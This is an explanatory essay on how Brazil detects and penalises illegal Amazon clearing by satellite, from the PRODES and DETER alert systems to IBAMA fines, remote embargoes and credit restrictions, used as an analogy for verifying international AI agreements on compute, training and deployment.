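# Satellite enforcement against deforestation and what it teaches about verifying AI agreements

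## Forest clearing and AI commitments: the two problems compared

Since 2004 Brazil has used satellites to find illegal forest clearing in the Amazon and send inspectors to it. A government institute compares images of the forest from different dates and reports where trees have disappeared to an environmental agency. Its officers can fine the people responsible, seize their machines and bar the use of the land. Clearing fell steeply in the years that followed, rose again when governments stopped acting on the alerts, and reached a record low in 2026.

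Researchers and diplomats are now discussing a similar problem: how one party could verify, or check from evidence, whether another keeps a promise about artificial intelligence, such as one not to train a model above a certain size. Inspectors can use on-site access, which is permission to enter a facility or install equipment in it. They can also use remote monitoring, which means observing an activity from outside the site by satellite, aircraft, records or signals. Brazil has two decades of experience with remote monitoring on a very large scale.

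Any comparison between the two is limited because Brazil polices private persons under its own law and on its own land, while an AI agreement would bind sovereign states, and no police force has authority over them. If a satellite image shows a fresh clearing in the state of Pará, Brazil can send an armed officer to issue fines, whereas a state that spots an unexplained data centre in another country can ask about it but has no such officer to send. A company's promise to its own government is closer to the Brazilian case, because that government can legislate, inspect and fine.

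### Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon

The Brazilian Amazon covers about 4.2 million square kilometres, nearly half the area of continental Europe. By 2004 people had cleared more than 600,000 square kilometres of it, close to 15% of the original forest (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, 2019). Most of them wanted the land and had little interest in the timber. Pasture occupied 63% of the cleared area and crops 6%, while forest was growing back on 23%. Some people cleared public forest to claim ownership of it, in a region where property rights have long been weak.

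Removing native vegetation in Brazil is legal only where an environmental authority has authorised it for that area. The rules depend on who holds the land. About 700,000 square kilometres are public forest not assigned to any use, where all clearing is illegal. Another 2.1 million are indigenous lands and protected areas, where the law either forbids clearing or allows it only under strict conditions. The remaining 1.4 million are private holdings and settlements from land reform. There, the Forest Code, Brazil's law on native vegetation, caps the cleared share of an Amazon property at 20%. Owners must also leave certain places uncleared, such as the forest along rivers.

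The exact share of clearing that breaks these rules is uncertain. Officials of the environment ministry and the federal environmental police told Assunção and colleagues in informal conversation that it was above 90%, but the deforestation data that the economists used did not separate legal clearings from illegal ones. The evidence that most clearing is illegal comes from the land categories above and from several studies that found very poor compliance on private properties. This evidence is good support for the general claim but weak support for any exact percentage. Satellite images can show that forest has gone, but showing that the clearing was illegal also requires records of permits and boundaries.

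Officers cannot patrol an area of this size on foot or by road. Parts of it are remote, and parts are dangerous for anyone who comes to enforce the law. Four names recur in the account of how Brazil got round this:

- INPE, the National Institute for Space Research, produces the deforestation data.
- IBAMA, the federal environmental agency, inspects, fines, seizes equipment and issues embargoes, which are orders barring the use of illegally cleared land.
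- PRODES is INPE's yearly satellite survey and the source of the official Amazon deforestation rate.
- DETER is INPE's rapid alert system, which gives inspectors the date and location of fresh clearings.

A forest clearing stays where it is, and somebody usually comes back to use it because the offender wanted the land. Assunção and colleagues call this spatial permanence, and it gives officers a fair chance of finding out who is responsible even after some delay. Speed still matters, because Brazilian law lets officers apply heavier penalties when they catch offenders in the act.

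### Compute, training and deployment

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further on narrower goals, such as following instructions or solving problems with checkable answers.

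Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its finished weights to answer a question or do a task, without changing them. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular model produces answers for millions of people, so the total can be very large. Training and inference use much the same chips, often in the same building.

Deployment means putting a trained model to use. The public notices when a company opens a model to customers. But a company can also deploy a model internally, for example to write its own software or do its own research, without anyone outside the company knowing that the model exists.

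Compute is the processing power, or the number of calculations, used to train or run a model. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A good AI chip of the early 2020s could perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the reduced precision used in training. Ten thousand of these chips perform 10^19 FLOP per second, so at full speed they reach 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A hundred thousand would need less than 12 days. Training runs take longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, but the total still depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A modest site can therefore reach the same total as a giant one by running longer.

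### What a party might promise

An AI agreement could contain several kinds of commitment, and they differ a good deal in what a breach would look like from outside.

A cap on training compute would forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar threshold, but crossing it triggers extra duties rather than a ban. The act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A cap has the advantage of being a single figure, but photographs cannot show whether a training run exceeded it. An observer who knows how many chips a building holds can calculate the most computing it could have done in a year, but cannot tell whether the chips spent the year on one forbidden run or ten thousand permitted ones.

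A limit on data centres would restrict the number, size or power supply of the buildings where companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. This is the commitment that most resembles a ban on clearing, because data centres are large, stay in one place and take months or years to build. Parties would probably also have to declare their existing sites, and the observer would then look for undeclared ones.

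Under a pause in training, the parties would stop developing new models, or only those above a certain level, for some period, while continuing to use their existing models. Their data centres would keep running and giving off heat, so an observer would have to distinguish training from other computation inside them, which is far harder than telling forest from pasture.

Under an agreement to delay release, a developer would have to wait, perhaps for safety tests, before deploying a model. An early public release would be obvious because customers would have the product, but early internal deployment could leave no outward sign.

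Aims such as these need further work before another party can test them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". An inspector could check a pledge that no site holds more than a set number of chips, but not a pledge to develop AI responsibly. Brazil had less of this work to do because the Forest Code already gave its inspectors percentages, boundaries and a list of permits.

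### Why checks from outside come first

The obvious way to check a data centre is to inspect it in person, but its owners have strong reasons to refuse. The weights of a finished model fit on a handful of disks, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Competitors could also learn from the layout of the machines, the software and the pattern of use. A state that runs military or intelligence work on the same chips would have reason to suspect a foreign inspector with a measuring instrument of spying.

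Many proposals for verifying AI agreements still depend on some cooperation from the inspected side. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit, but an auditor needs someone to provide access to records. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), an explainer by the pseudonymous writer josefely, separates methods that one side can use alone from methods that both must agree on.

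Remote monitoring belongs mostly to the first group. A state can photograph another's territory from orbit, study its electricity supply and read its companies' accounts without permission. These checks could therefore begin soonest, before the parties trust each other enough to admit inspectors, which is why Brazil's long record with this kind of evidence is relevant.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

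In practice there was little to verify, because the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, had begun to talk about AI risk but had accepted no binding limits on compute, training or release.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. The two governments published separate statements, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the English version of the Chinese text refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but using two names for the regulated technology would invite disputes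 in a treaty that set limits on it.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were worth having. An incident channel depends on each side volunteering information, while verification is meant for cases in which a party would rather withhold it.

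Expectations were somewhat higher for the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on November 19, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

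The most specific promise to come out of Shenzhen concerned military AI. Bessent said on November 20 that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations, which is a much narrower promise. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, a point made in the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Under either wording, the commitment concerns who decides what within a chain of command, which satellites cannot observe.

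Meanwhile, the United States limits China's access to computing power through export controls, which do not require China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips again, this time covering chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These controls also affect the talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI development if it would keep China permanently in second place.

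Wider forums offer no quick substitute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, the group of large economies. A White House official said in September that Washington would press the members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, has instead proposed a Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the effort but adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

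### The five links

Satellite enforcement works as a chain of five links: see the violation, identify who is responsible, respond, penalise, and keep the will to do so. The first four can be put as a product. If p is the chance that an offender ends up paying a penalty, then

p = p(see) × p(identify) × p(respond) × p(penalise),

where each term is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each is 0.8. Then p is about 0.41. Perfect detection would raise it to 0.51. If officers respond to only one alert in ten, p drops to 0.05, however good the satellites are. What deters a would-be offender is this product, multiplied by the size of the penalty, and a better camera improves only one term of it.

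Satellites improved detection more than any other part of enforcement in Brazil. Forest protection can tolerate far more missed violations than an AI agreement can. A system that misses a tenth of the clearings still helps the forest because the government can act on the rest, whereas an AI agreement might fail because of a single large training run that nobody noticed.

Brazilian officers can identify the offender by matching a clearing to a property or waiting for someone to bring in cattle. A data centre also has an owner and an address, but the owner may be renting its chips to a customer on another continent, which is why the American restrictions of November reach beyond China's borders. The finished model, unlike a pasture, can also be moved from the place where it was made.

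The legal difference affects both the response to a violation and the penalty for it. IBAMA's officers can enter the land, stop the work and destroy or seize a bulldozer. A state that suspects another of breaking an AI agreement would first have to persuade others that its evidence was sound, perhaps while protecting the intelligence source behind it. Any penalty would be an act of foreign policy, with drawbacks for the state that imposed it.

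The will to enforce is not a term in the formula because, over the years, it determines the other terms. Money for inspectors, political cover for them and readiness to collect fines all depend on it. There is some public support in the United States for slowing AI, and josefely cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But securing a budget for inspectors takes much more than a favorable poll. In Brazil, a new government could resume enforcement that an earlier one had let lapse, and INPE's images were still available to work from. An agreement between two states can lose the support of either government.

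## How satellites turn forest loss into alerts

The first of the five links, seeing the violation, depends on comparing two images of the same place. A satellite's camera records the sunlight reflected from the ground as a grid of pixels, with one value per pixel for each band of colour. Forest and bare soil reflect light differently. In the colour scheme that INPE's analysts use, newly exposed soil appears magenta, with a smooth texture and sharp edges against the surrounding forest (Maurano, 2024, *Explorando as potencialidades da plataforma Terrabrasilis para monitoramento do desmatamento*).

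### From an image to IBAMA

Leal Filho et al. (2026), a group that includes INPE staff, describe how DETER works today. INPE processes each image as soon as it arrives. A mask hides land that PRODES has already recorded as deforested, so interpreters look only at what was still forest. They look for patches that have changed, outline them and assign each to a class, such as clearing with exposed soil, clearing with new vegetation, mining, selective logging or burn scar. A separate team audits the outlines. INPE then sends them to IBAMA and other agencies as alerts, with dates and coordinates.

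INPE has experimented with automatic methods for years, but in most of DETER a trained person still decides what counts as a clearing.

### One system for accuracy, one for speed

PRODES makes the same comparison once a year. Analysts need at least one image from the current year and images from the two years before. They record a patch as new deforestation only if the forest there was still largely intact in the previous year's image. The PRODES year runs from August to July, and INPE prefers images from the dry season, when there is less cloud and cleared land is easier to see. Until 2023, most of the images came from Landsat, a series of American satellites whose images have 30-metre pixels. A senior auditor reviews the whole map before INPE publishes it.

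PRODES records only the complete or near-complete loss of primary forest, meaning forest that nobody has cleared before. The official rate also leaves out patches smaller than 6.25 hectares. Almeida, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental*, trace that limit to INPE's first maps, which analysts drew on tracing paper laid over prints at a scale of 1:250,000. The smallest patch they could map was one square millimetre, which represents a square 250 metres on each side, or 6.25 hectares. A patch of that size fills about 70 Landsat pixels, so the images could show much smaller ones. INPE has kept the limit so that annual rates remain comparable back to 1988.

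An annual map is of little use to an officer trying to catch forest clearing in progress. The first version of DETER, launched in 2004, therefore used MODIS, a sensor on NASA's Terra satellite that photographs the entire Amazon every day. It can do this because it scans a strip more than 2,000 kilometres wide, compared with 185 for Landsat, but its pixels are 250 metres across. INPE at first combined the daily images into a map of alerts every two weeks, then issued alerts every weekday from 2011. This version could detect changes larger than 25 hectares and produced more than 70,000 alerts between 2004 and 2017, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2019), the magazine of São Paulo's research foundation.

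DETER can detect clearings months before PRODES does. In one area that Leal Filho et al. show, DETER picked up three clearings in February 2023 and the rest by May, while PRODES recorded them only in late August. Publication adds to the delay for PRODES. A patch felled in September 2024 counted toward the PRODES year that ended in July 2025, and INPE published its estimate for that year in October 2025.

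Because DETER has to be fast, INPE accepts that it will miss some clearings (omission errors). It keeps false alarms (commission errors) low because they can waste field trips. The total area of the alerts is therefore a poor measure of deforestation. For August 2025 to July 2026, Almeida (2026) reported alerts covering 2,874 square kilometres, while INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) gives a PRODES estimate of 3,335 for the same period. Parties to an AI agreement could also separate alerts from measurement, because evidence that justifies an urgent question need not be strong enough to support an accusation.

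### Why a small clearing vanishes at 250 metres

A square clearing of 9 hectares, 300 metres on each side, is larger than a MODIS pixel, which covers 6.25 hectares, but usually no pixel shows only soil. A pixel falls wholly inside the clearing only if the grid lines up with the clearing's edges to within 50 metres in both directions. If the clearing lies at a random position, the chance of this is 50/250 in each direction, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% overall. In the other 96% of positions, every pixel that touches the clearing also contains forest. In the worst position, the clearing is centred on a corner where four pixels meet and fills 36% of each.

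A mixed pixel stores a blend. If f is the share of the pixel that is soil, the stored value is roughly

value = f × soil + (1 − f) × forest.

*Detecção em tempo quase real de desflorestamento na Amazônia brasileira* sets out DETER's original method, which used a spectral mixing model to estimate the share of each type of surface in a pixel from their blended signal. The model can estimate that a pixel is about one-third soil, but not whether someone has cleared a third of it completely or thinned the trees across all of it. An analyst looking at four such pixels sees a faint smudge with no visible edges.

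At 30 metres the same clearing fills at least 81 pixels with bare soil, wherever it falls on the grid, and they form a recognisable square. The clearing would enter the PRODES map and the official rate, but the first DETER would probably have issued no alert. For MODIS, 25 hectares was a sensible limit because a square of that size is 500 metres on each side, twice the width of a pixel, so it always contains at least one whole pixel. Real clearings are less regular, and a long thin one could be larger than 25 hectares without filling a single pixel.

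### What the method leaves out

Cloud hides the ground from any camera that relies on sunlight. DETER detects less from November to April, the cloudiest months, and INPE cannot tell from the images alone how much of the drop is due to cloud and how much to a real pause in clearing during the rains. Assunção and colleagues later used this defect as a natural experiment on enforcement. Cloud affects PRODES less because it can use images from the whole dry season. Even so, an average of 266,165 square kilometres a year, an area larger than the United Kingdom, went unobserved between 2000 and 2024, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025). INPE had to estimate the losses under the cloud to calculate a deforestation rate.

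Clearings that PRODES misses in one year and finds in the next go into a separate class called residue. Because nobody knows exactly when these clearings happened, INPE advises against using them to judge whether a property complies with the law, so they can stay out of the evidence even after INPE has found them.

The mask also creates a blind spot. Once PRODES has recorded a place as deforested, it stays in the mask permanently, even if trees grow back. DETER excludes masked areas too, so neither system detects the clearing of regrowth. According to Climate Policy Initiative's *What Does the Surge in Amazon Regeneration Mean for Brazil?*, regrowth covered more than 17 million hectares by 2014, but researchers did not see how fast it had grown until 2016. Censipam, another federal agency that monitors the Amazon, includes areas of regrowth in its own alerts. In 2025 it found 125,746 hectares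 of cleared secondary forest, 18.7% of all the clearing it recorded. The omission fits PRODES's purpose, which is to track the loss of primary forest, but a reader who takes the official rate as a measure of all tree clearing will underestimate the total.

For most of its history PRODES also did not cover the Amazon's natural savannas and grasslands. INPE began to report on them in 2023. By then they had lost almost 30,000 square kilometres, about a tenth of their extent, according to *Monitoramento oficial da vegetação nativa brasileira por imagens de satélite* (Almeida, Perez and colleagues, 2025).

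Degradation is damage from logging or fire that leaves part of the forest standing. PRODES counts degraded forest only once the canopy is completely gone. Since 2015 DETER has issued separate alerts for degradation, which can cover a much larger area than clearing does. Leal Filho et al. found about 57,600 square kilometres of degradation alerts in 2024, a year of severe drought in which burn scars dominated. By comparison, the PRODES rate for clearing was 6,518 square kilometres in the twelve months to July 2024.

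### Finer cameras and radar

In August 2015 INPE began running a new version of DETER on images from CBERS-4, a satellite that Brazil built with China, whose wide-field camera has 64-metre pixels. The smallest clearing that DETER reports fell from 25 hectares to about 3. INPE ran the old and new versions side by side for six months. According to INPE's launch slides (2017), the old version reported 1,926 square kilometres of alerts and the new one 2,795, or 45% more. About 84% of the new version's alerts were smaller than 25 hectares, and these made up more than half of its total alert area. INPE (2020) advises against comparing DETER figures from before and after the switch to the new version.

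INPE checks the alerts against sharper commercial images. Maurano reports that 85% of the 54,274 alerts it checked from August 2020 to January 2024 were correct. Those were about two-thirds of the alerts issued. One false alarm in seven is tolerable when the next step is a visit by an officer, but it would be far too many if each alert led straight to a penalty.

In 2024, PRODES moved to the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10-metre pixels, and filled the gaps under cloud with radar from Sentinel-1. In the priority areas on which INPE bases its first yearly estimate, the unobserved area fell to zero. The image dates were spread over an average of 171 days each year from 2008 to 2024, but over only 48 days in 2025, so each PRODES year now covers closer to twelve months everywhere. Analysts now map patches down to 1 hectare, although the official rate still omits those below 6.25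 hectares.

A European Union law on imports linked to deforestation led INPE to map clearings down to half a hectare. This added 16,295 square kilometres to the PRODES total for all of Brazil up to 2020, according to INPE's *O valor de incremento de desmatamento/supressão de vegetação nativa referente ao mapeamento* (2025). That is about 0.5% of the native vegetation the country had lost by 2023. Small patches therefore hardly matter to the accumulated total, but they matter much more in a stream of fresh alerts, as the 2015 DETER comparison showed.

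Radar satellites can observe forest through cloud because they send out microwave pulses that pass through it and measure what comes back. Intact forest returns a strong signal, which drops when the trees are gone. DETER-R, INPE's radar version of DETER, searched Sentinel-1 images for such drops automatically from November 2021 to August 2024. It flagged about 1.6 million hectares, with an estimated false-alarm rate of 0.26%. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) explains that INPE then shut it down because it depended on Google Earth Engine, a commercial platform for processing satellite images. Its successor, DETER-RT, was still in development when the paper was written, and every DETER system in operation in August 2025 again relied on cameras and human interpreters. This left the alert system, which needs to work every month, without a solution to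 the cloud problem, although the yearly survey had one.

Reis and colleagues also tested nine versions of the DETER-RT software on 26 test areas. When they required a larger drop in the signal before raising an alert, false alarms fell but missed clearings rose. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, so somebody has to decide which is worse.

### Alerts from outside the government

Two university groups publish alerts independently of INPE's analysts. GLAD, a laboratory at the University of Maryland, uses Landsat images and issues an alert for any pixel that loses more than half of its tree cover. It has since added GLAD-S2, which uses Sentinel-2 images. Wageningen University in the Netherlands produces RADD (Radar for Detecting Deforestation), which uses Sentinel-1.

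RADD issues an alert when a single new image makes forest loss more than 85% probable. If later images raise the probability to 97.5% within 90 days, the alert becomes "high confidence", according to the data description on Open Net Zero. Users can act on the early alert or wait if they need proof. Waiting can improve accuracy, as a test of GLAD in Peru shows. Hansen (2018), the Maryland scientist who leads GLAD, found that 86.5% of alerts were correct in a sample that deliberately included the places most prone to error. Accuracy rose to 99% when he excluded pixels on the edges of clearings and alerts based on one observation. For RADD, Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert* reports 2% false alarms and 5% missed events. That test covered only confirmed alerts for disturbances above 0.2 hectares in the Congo Basin, so the rates in Brazil could differ.

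| System | Images and pixel size | Smallest patch | How often | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DETER, 2004–2017 | MODIS, 250 m | 25 ha | Every two weeks, weekdays from 2011 | Assunção and colleagues; Pesquisa FAPESP |
| DETER since 2015 | CBERS-4, later also CBERS-4A and Amazonia-1, 64 m | 3 ha | Daily | INPE; Maurano |
| PRODES since 2024 | Sentinel-2, 10 m, with Sentinel-1 radar, 20 m | 1 ha mapped, 6.25 ha counted | Yearly | Almeida and colleagues |
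| DETER-R, 2021–2024 | Sentinel-1 radar | 1 ha, later 0.4 ha | Daily processing | Reis and colleagues |
| GLAD | Landsat, 30 m | One pixel, 0.09 ha | New image up to every 8 days | GLAD |
| RADD | Sentinel-1 radar, 10 m | 0.1 ha | New image every 6 to 12 days | Open Net Zero |

### Why public data mattered

From 1988 to 2000 INPE published only one number a year, the deforestation rate. Maurano notes that maps followed after 2002. The maps let outsiders check INPE's findings for any patch of ground against their own images, which they could hardly do with a national total. INPE now offers the PRODES and DETER data as free downloads that require no registration. IBAMA and its partner agencies receive new alerts at once, and the public gets them after a short delay that gives officers a head start. The delay was five days when INPE launched the new DETER.

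The images are also free, so outsiders can repeat the work from the start. Imazon (2026), a Brazilian research institute, runs its own alert system and found 309 square kilometres of deforestation in June 2026, 5% less than a year earlier. Its monthly totals may not match INPE's because the methods differ. But a government that falsified INPE's figures would have to explain why a series it does not control showed the opposite trend.

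Independent tests of the maps support the official figures. INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) reports that the Federal University of Goiás checked the 2022 PRODES map of the Amazon at 1,495 points and found an overall accuracy of 98.8%. Overall accuracy can be high even when a map misses rare events. If 1% of a forest disappeared in a year, a map showing no clearing would still be right for about 99% of the area. The university reduced this problem by sampling recent clearings and the forest near them as well as remote forest, but the single figure does not separate missed clearings from false ones.

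INPE also cites the small number of complaints as evidence of quality. Up to 2024, users had contested only 683 of the 6.5 million patches in the national database, and INPE removed about 2.5% of those 683 after review. INPE writes that any citizen may ask for a review, but its guide describes a procedure for landowners and the companies that represent them, who must name the property and the patch they dispute. Landowners have good reason to report a false clearing but no reason to report one that INPE missed, so the small number of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks. People with their own images, such as Imazon's analysts, have to find the missed clearings.

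## From an alert to a penalty

Suppose DETER issues an alert for 40 hectares of newly exposed soil in Altamira, a municipality in Pará with some of the heaviest clearing in the Amazon. IBAMA now knows where the forest was lost and roughly when. To penalize anyone, the agency still has to decide that this clearing deserves attention, check that nobody had a permit, find out who is responsible, impose a sanction and defend it on appeal.

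### Choosing where to go

Before DETER, IBAMA chose its targets mostly from its own intelligence and anonymous calls to a hotline. Its analysts now lay INPE's alerts over maps of indigenous lands, protected areas, public forests, land-reform settlements and registered farms, and rank the alerts with a system called Crotalus, according to IBAMA's *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), the agency's annual report for 2025. In 2025, they also used AI tools to draw 49 maps predicting where people would clear forest in the following 15 days. If a clearing permit in another database, Sinaflor, covers the 40 hectares, the case ends.

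IBAMA has to be selective because it has only 750 inspectors for the whole of Brazil (Mongabay, 2026). That is about one for every 11,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Jamaica. Inspectors travel long distances, and even after the helicopter fleet grew from five to seven in 2025, Jair Schmitt, the agency's acting president, said an agent in the field imposes two embargoes a day.

### Why officers have to arrive early

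Officers who find an illegal clearing almost always issue a fine, but whether they can do more depends on what is still there. A tractor is too expensive to leave idle in the forest, so its owner moves it once the trees are down. Assunção and colleagues point out that officers could therefore seize or destroy machinery only if they interrupted the work. If a team reaches Altamira in time, the owner loses the tractor that day, but a team that arrives a month later may find only stumps and cattle.

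Officers often burn the machines on the spot, especially at illegal mines, because hauling a dredger out of the forest is impractical. Wallace Lopes, who represents the federal environmental agents' association, told Mongabay that miners would restart any equipment left behind within ten minutes. The owner can contest the seizure afterwards, but has no machine in the meantime. In 70% of its raids, IBAMA uses measures that take effect immediately, such as seizures and embargoes.

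Timing would matter similarly for a cap on training compute. An inspector who learns of a forbidden training run while it is under way can still demand that it stop. Once the run has finished, the weights exist and the developer may have copied them elsewhere.

### Putting a name to a clearing

If the officers find nobody, they can wait for someone to come back and use the land, or look up who has declared it in the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR), a digital map on which landholders mark the boundaries of their properties. Pará and Mato Grosso began requiring large landowners to register in the mid-2000s, and the Forest Code of 2012 extended the requirement to the whole country. According to *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016), from 2008 the federal government matched PRODES maps with property data to identify the owners of newly cleared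 land, who could then face fines, embargoes or prison.

If the 40 hectares lie inside a registered farm, IBAMA can link them to a named person without visiting the site. Its analysts compare images from several dates to establish when the forest was cleared and who the declared owner was at the time. In 2025 this work, called Operation Remote Control, led to 1,216 fines worth R$380 million (Brazilian reais) and 1,271 embargoes covering 172,516 hectares.

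The registry's weakness is that landholders draw the boundaries themselves and state agencies are slow to check them. An entry in the CAR does not prove ownership, but someone who has invaded public forest can register it as a farm and cite the entry to support their claim. They can also register it in a relative's name. The registry therefore shows who claims a piece of land, but that person may not have cleared it. It may list several people if claims overlap, or nobody if the land is unregistered. For this reason, federal prosecutors have brought some deforestation lawsuits against unidentified defendants.

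Even so, banks may not give farm credit to a property that is missing from the CAR. A land grabber who wants a loan therefore has to file a declaration, and even a false one gives the authorities a name and a map. A register of AI data centres would share the CAR's defect, because the owners would write the entries and somebody else would have to check them.

### Fines

Fines are IBAMA's most common sanction, but offenders rarely pay them. In 2025 the agency issued 14,644 infraction notices for environmental offences of all kinds, with fines of R$3.68 billion. That year offenders settled 2,166 cases for R$50.9 million, by paying at once, paying in instalments or funding environmental projects. That is 1.4% of the value of the new fines. The ratio is rough, because many of the settled cases were older and the total leaves out money collected after a final ruling.

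Earlier figures are similar. According to Mongabay (2025), IBAMA reported in 2017 that it had issued about 8,000 fines a year since 2010, worth more than R$4 billion annually, and that payments had never exceeded 4%. Lopes finds that less than 5% of the value of fines is paid. Toledo's *Only 3 out of 100 environmental fines get paid in Brazil* gives a similar figure for the number of fines.

Offenders can appeal at two levels within IBAMA and then go to court. The agency made 8,379 first-level decisions in 2025, compared with the 14,644 new notices, and blamed a staff shortage for missing its target. It also closed 14.2% of the cases from before 2024. If it closes the same number every year, the rest of them will take about six more years.

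Delay helps the offender because the state's right to punish expires. Under the federal decree on environmental sanctions, a case lapses if it goes more than three years without movement. Curto News' *Ibama's maneuver could lead to the prescription of fines totaling billions* relays a Folha de S.Paulo investigation which found that the official who judged appeals had decided that certain procedural orders did not restart this period. That decision put 45,000 fines worth R$18.8 billion at risk.

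Federal prosecutors can also sue for compensation. Agência Brasil's *Deforestation in Amazon* (2025) reports that Imazon tracked 3,551 civil suits that prosecutors filed between 2017 and 2020 over 265,000 hectares of clearing. By December 2023, judges had ruled on 2,028 of them and found some form of liability in 695. Defendants had paid in 37 cases, which is 5% of those with liability (the headline figure) and 1% of all the suits. They had paid R$652,300 of the R$251.9 million that judges had ordered, or about a quarter of 1%. Some of the remaining cases may yet end in payment.

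Using satellite evidence in court was more successful than collecting money. Imazon's Brenda Brito said that courts had consistently upheld convictions that relied on images and databases, although some first-instance judges still rejected such evidence.

### Embargoes from the office

An embargo takes effect immediately, before any appeal. Banks cannot lend against the land, and slaughterhouses and grain traders that screen their suppliers may refuse what it produces. Delay protects an offender from a fine, but it works against him under an embargo because he cannot legally use the land while he appeals. Because an embargo applies to the land itself, IBAMA can impose one by public notice even if it does not know who cut down the trees, which is the hardest thing to establish in many cases.

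Since 2016 the agency has issued embargoes based on images alone. IBAMA (2025) set out the steps in slides for Congress. Officials take recent clearings from PRODES, remove any that are already under embargo or have a permit, embargo the rest, and publish a notice telling people not to occupy the land. They can wait for PRODES, the more accurate map, because an embargo does not depend on catching anyone clearing the land.

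According to Schmitt, IBAMA issues around 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering some 500,000 hectares, and about half are now remote. A remote embargo costs R$3.54 per hectare, compared with about R$50 for one issued in the field, and an agent can issue up to ten remote embargoes a day.

Landholders object that they learn of the embargo only when it is already hurting them. In May 2025 politicians and farmers from Pará went to Brasília to protest after IBAMA embargoed 544 properties in Altamira. They have a point, since a map can be wrong or a permit can be missing from the database. But a hearing beforehand would let the land stay in use until the hearing ended, and this is the flaw that has made fines so weak. The lower house of Congress nevertheless passed a bill in May 2026 that would allow sanctions only after notification, according to Correio Braziliense's *PL restringe fiscalizações*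 (2026).

Some judges have also sided with landholders. The Supreme Court (STF) decision in *ADPF 743 / DF* recounts that federal courts were suspending embargoes in 2025, when the government had promised to embargo 300,000 hectares, and that IBAMA asked the STF to step in. IBAMA also began to compare PRODES more strictly with the CAR and with permits, to avoid embargoes that it would later have to lift. It said this was why it embargoed 511,965 hectares nationwide in 2025, a fifth less than its own target.

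Embargoed land does not necessarily return to forest. IBAMA used satellite measurements of vegetation to check 3,979 embargoed areas, covering 1.2 million hectares, and found no sign of recovery in 82.8% of them. Poor soil, too little time or cattle could each explain part of this. Inspectors do raid embargoed ranches, but two such operations in 2025 seized animals worth about R$4.1 million in total, which is very little relative to the area checked.

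### Farm credit and the priority list

The government has relied more and more on refusing loans, which doesn't require sending agents out by helicopter. From 2008, as Richards and colleagues describe, it restricted credit in counties where PRODES showed high levels of clearing. In December 2024 the National Monetary Council, which sets the rules for farm lending, went further. Its Resolution 5,193 told banks to check whether PRODES showed clearing on a property after July 2019 before lending against it. The checks were originally due to begin in January 2026, with larger properties first. A borrower whose farm is flagged can still qualify by producing a permit, a formal commitment to repair the damage or proof that the map is mistaken.

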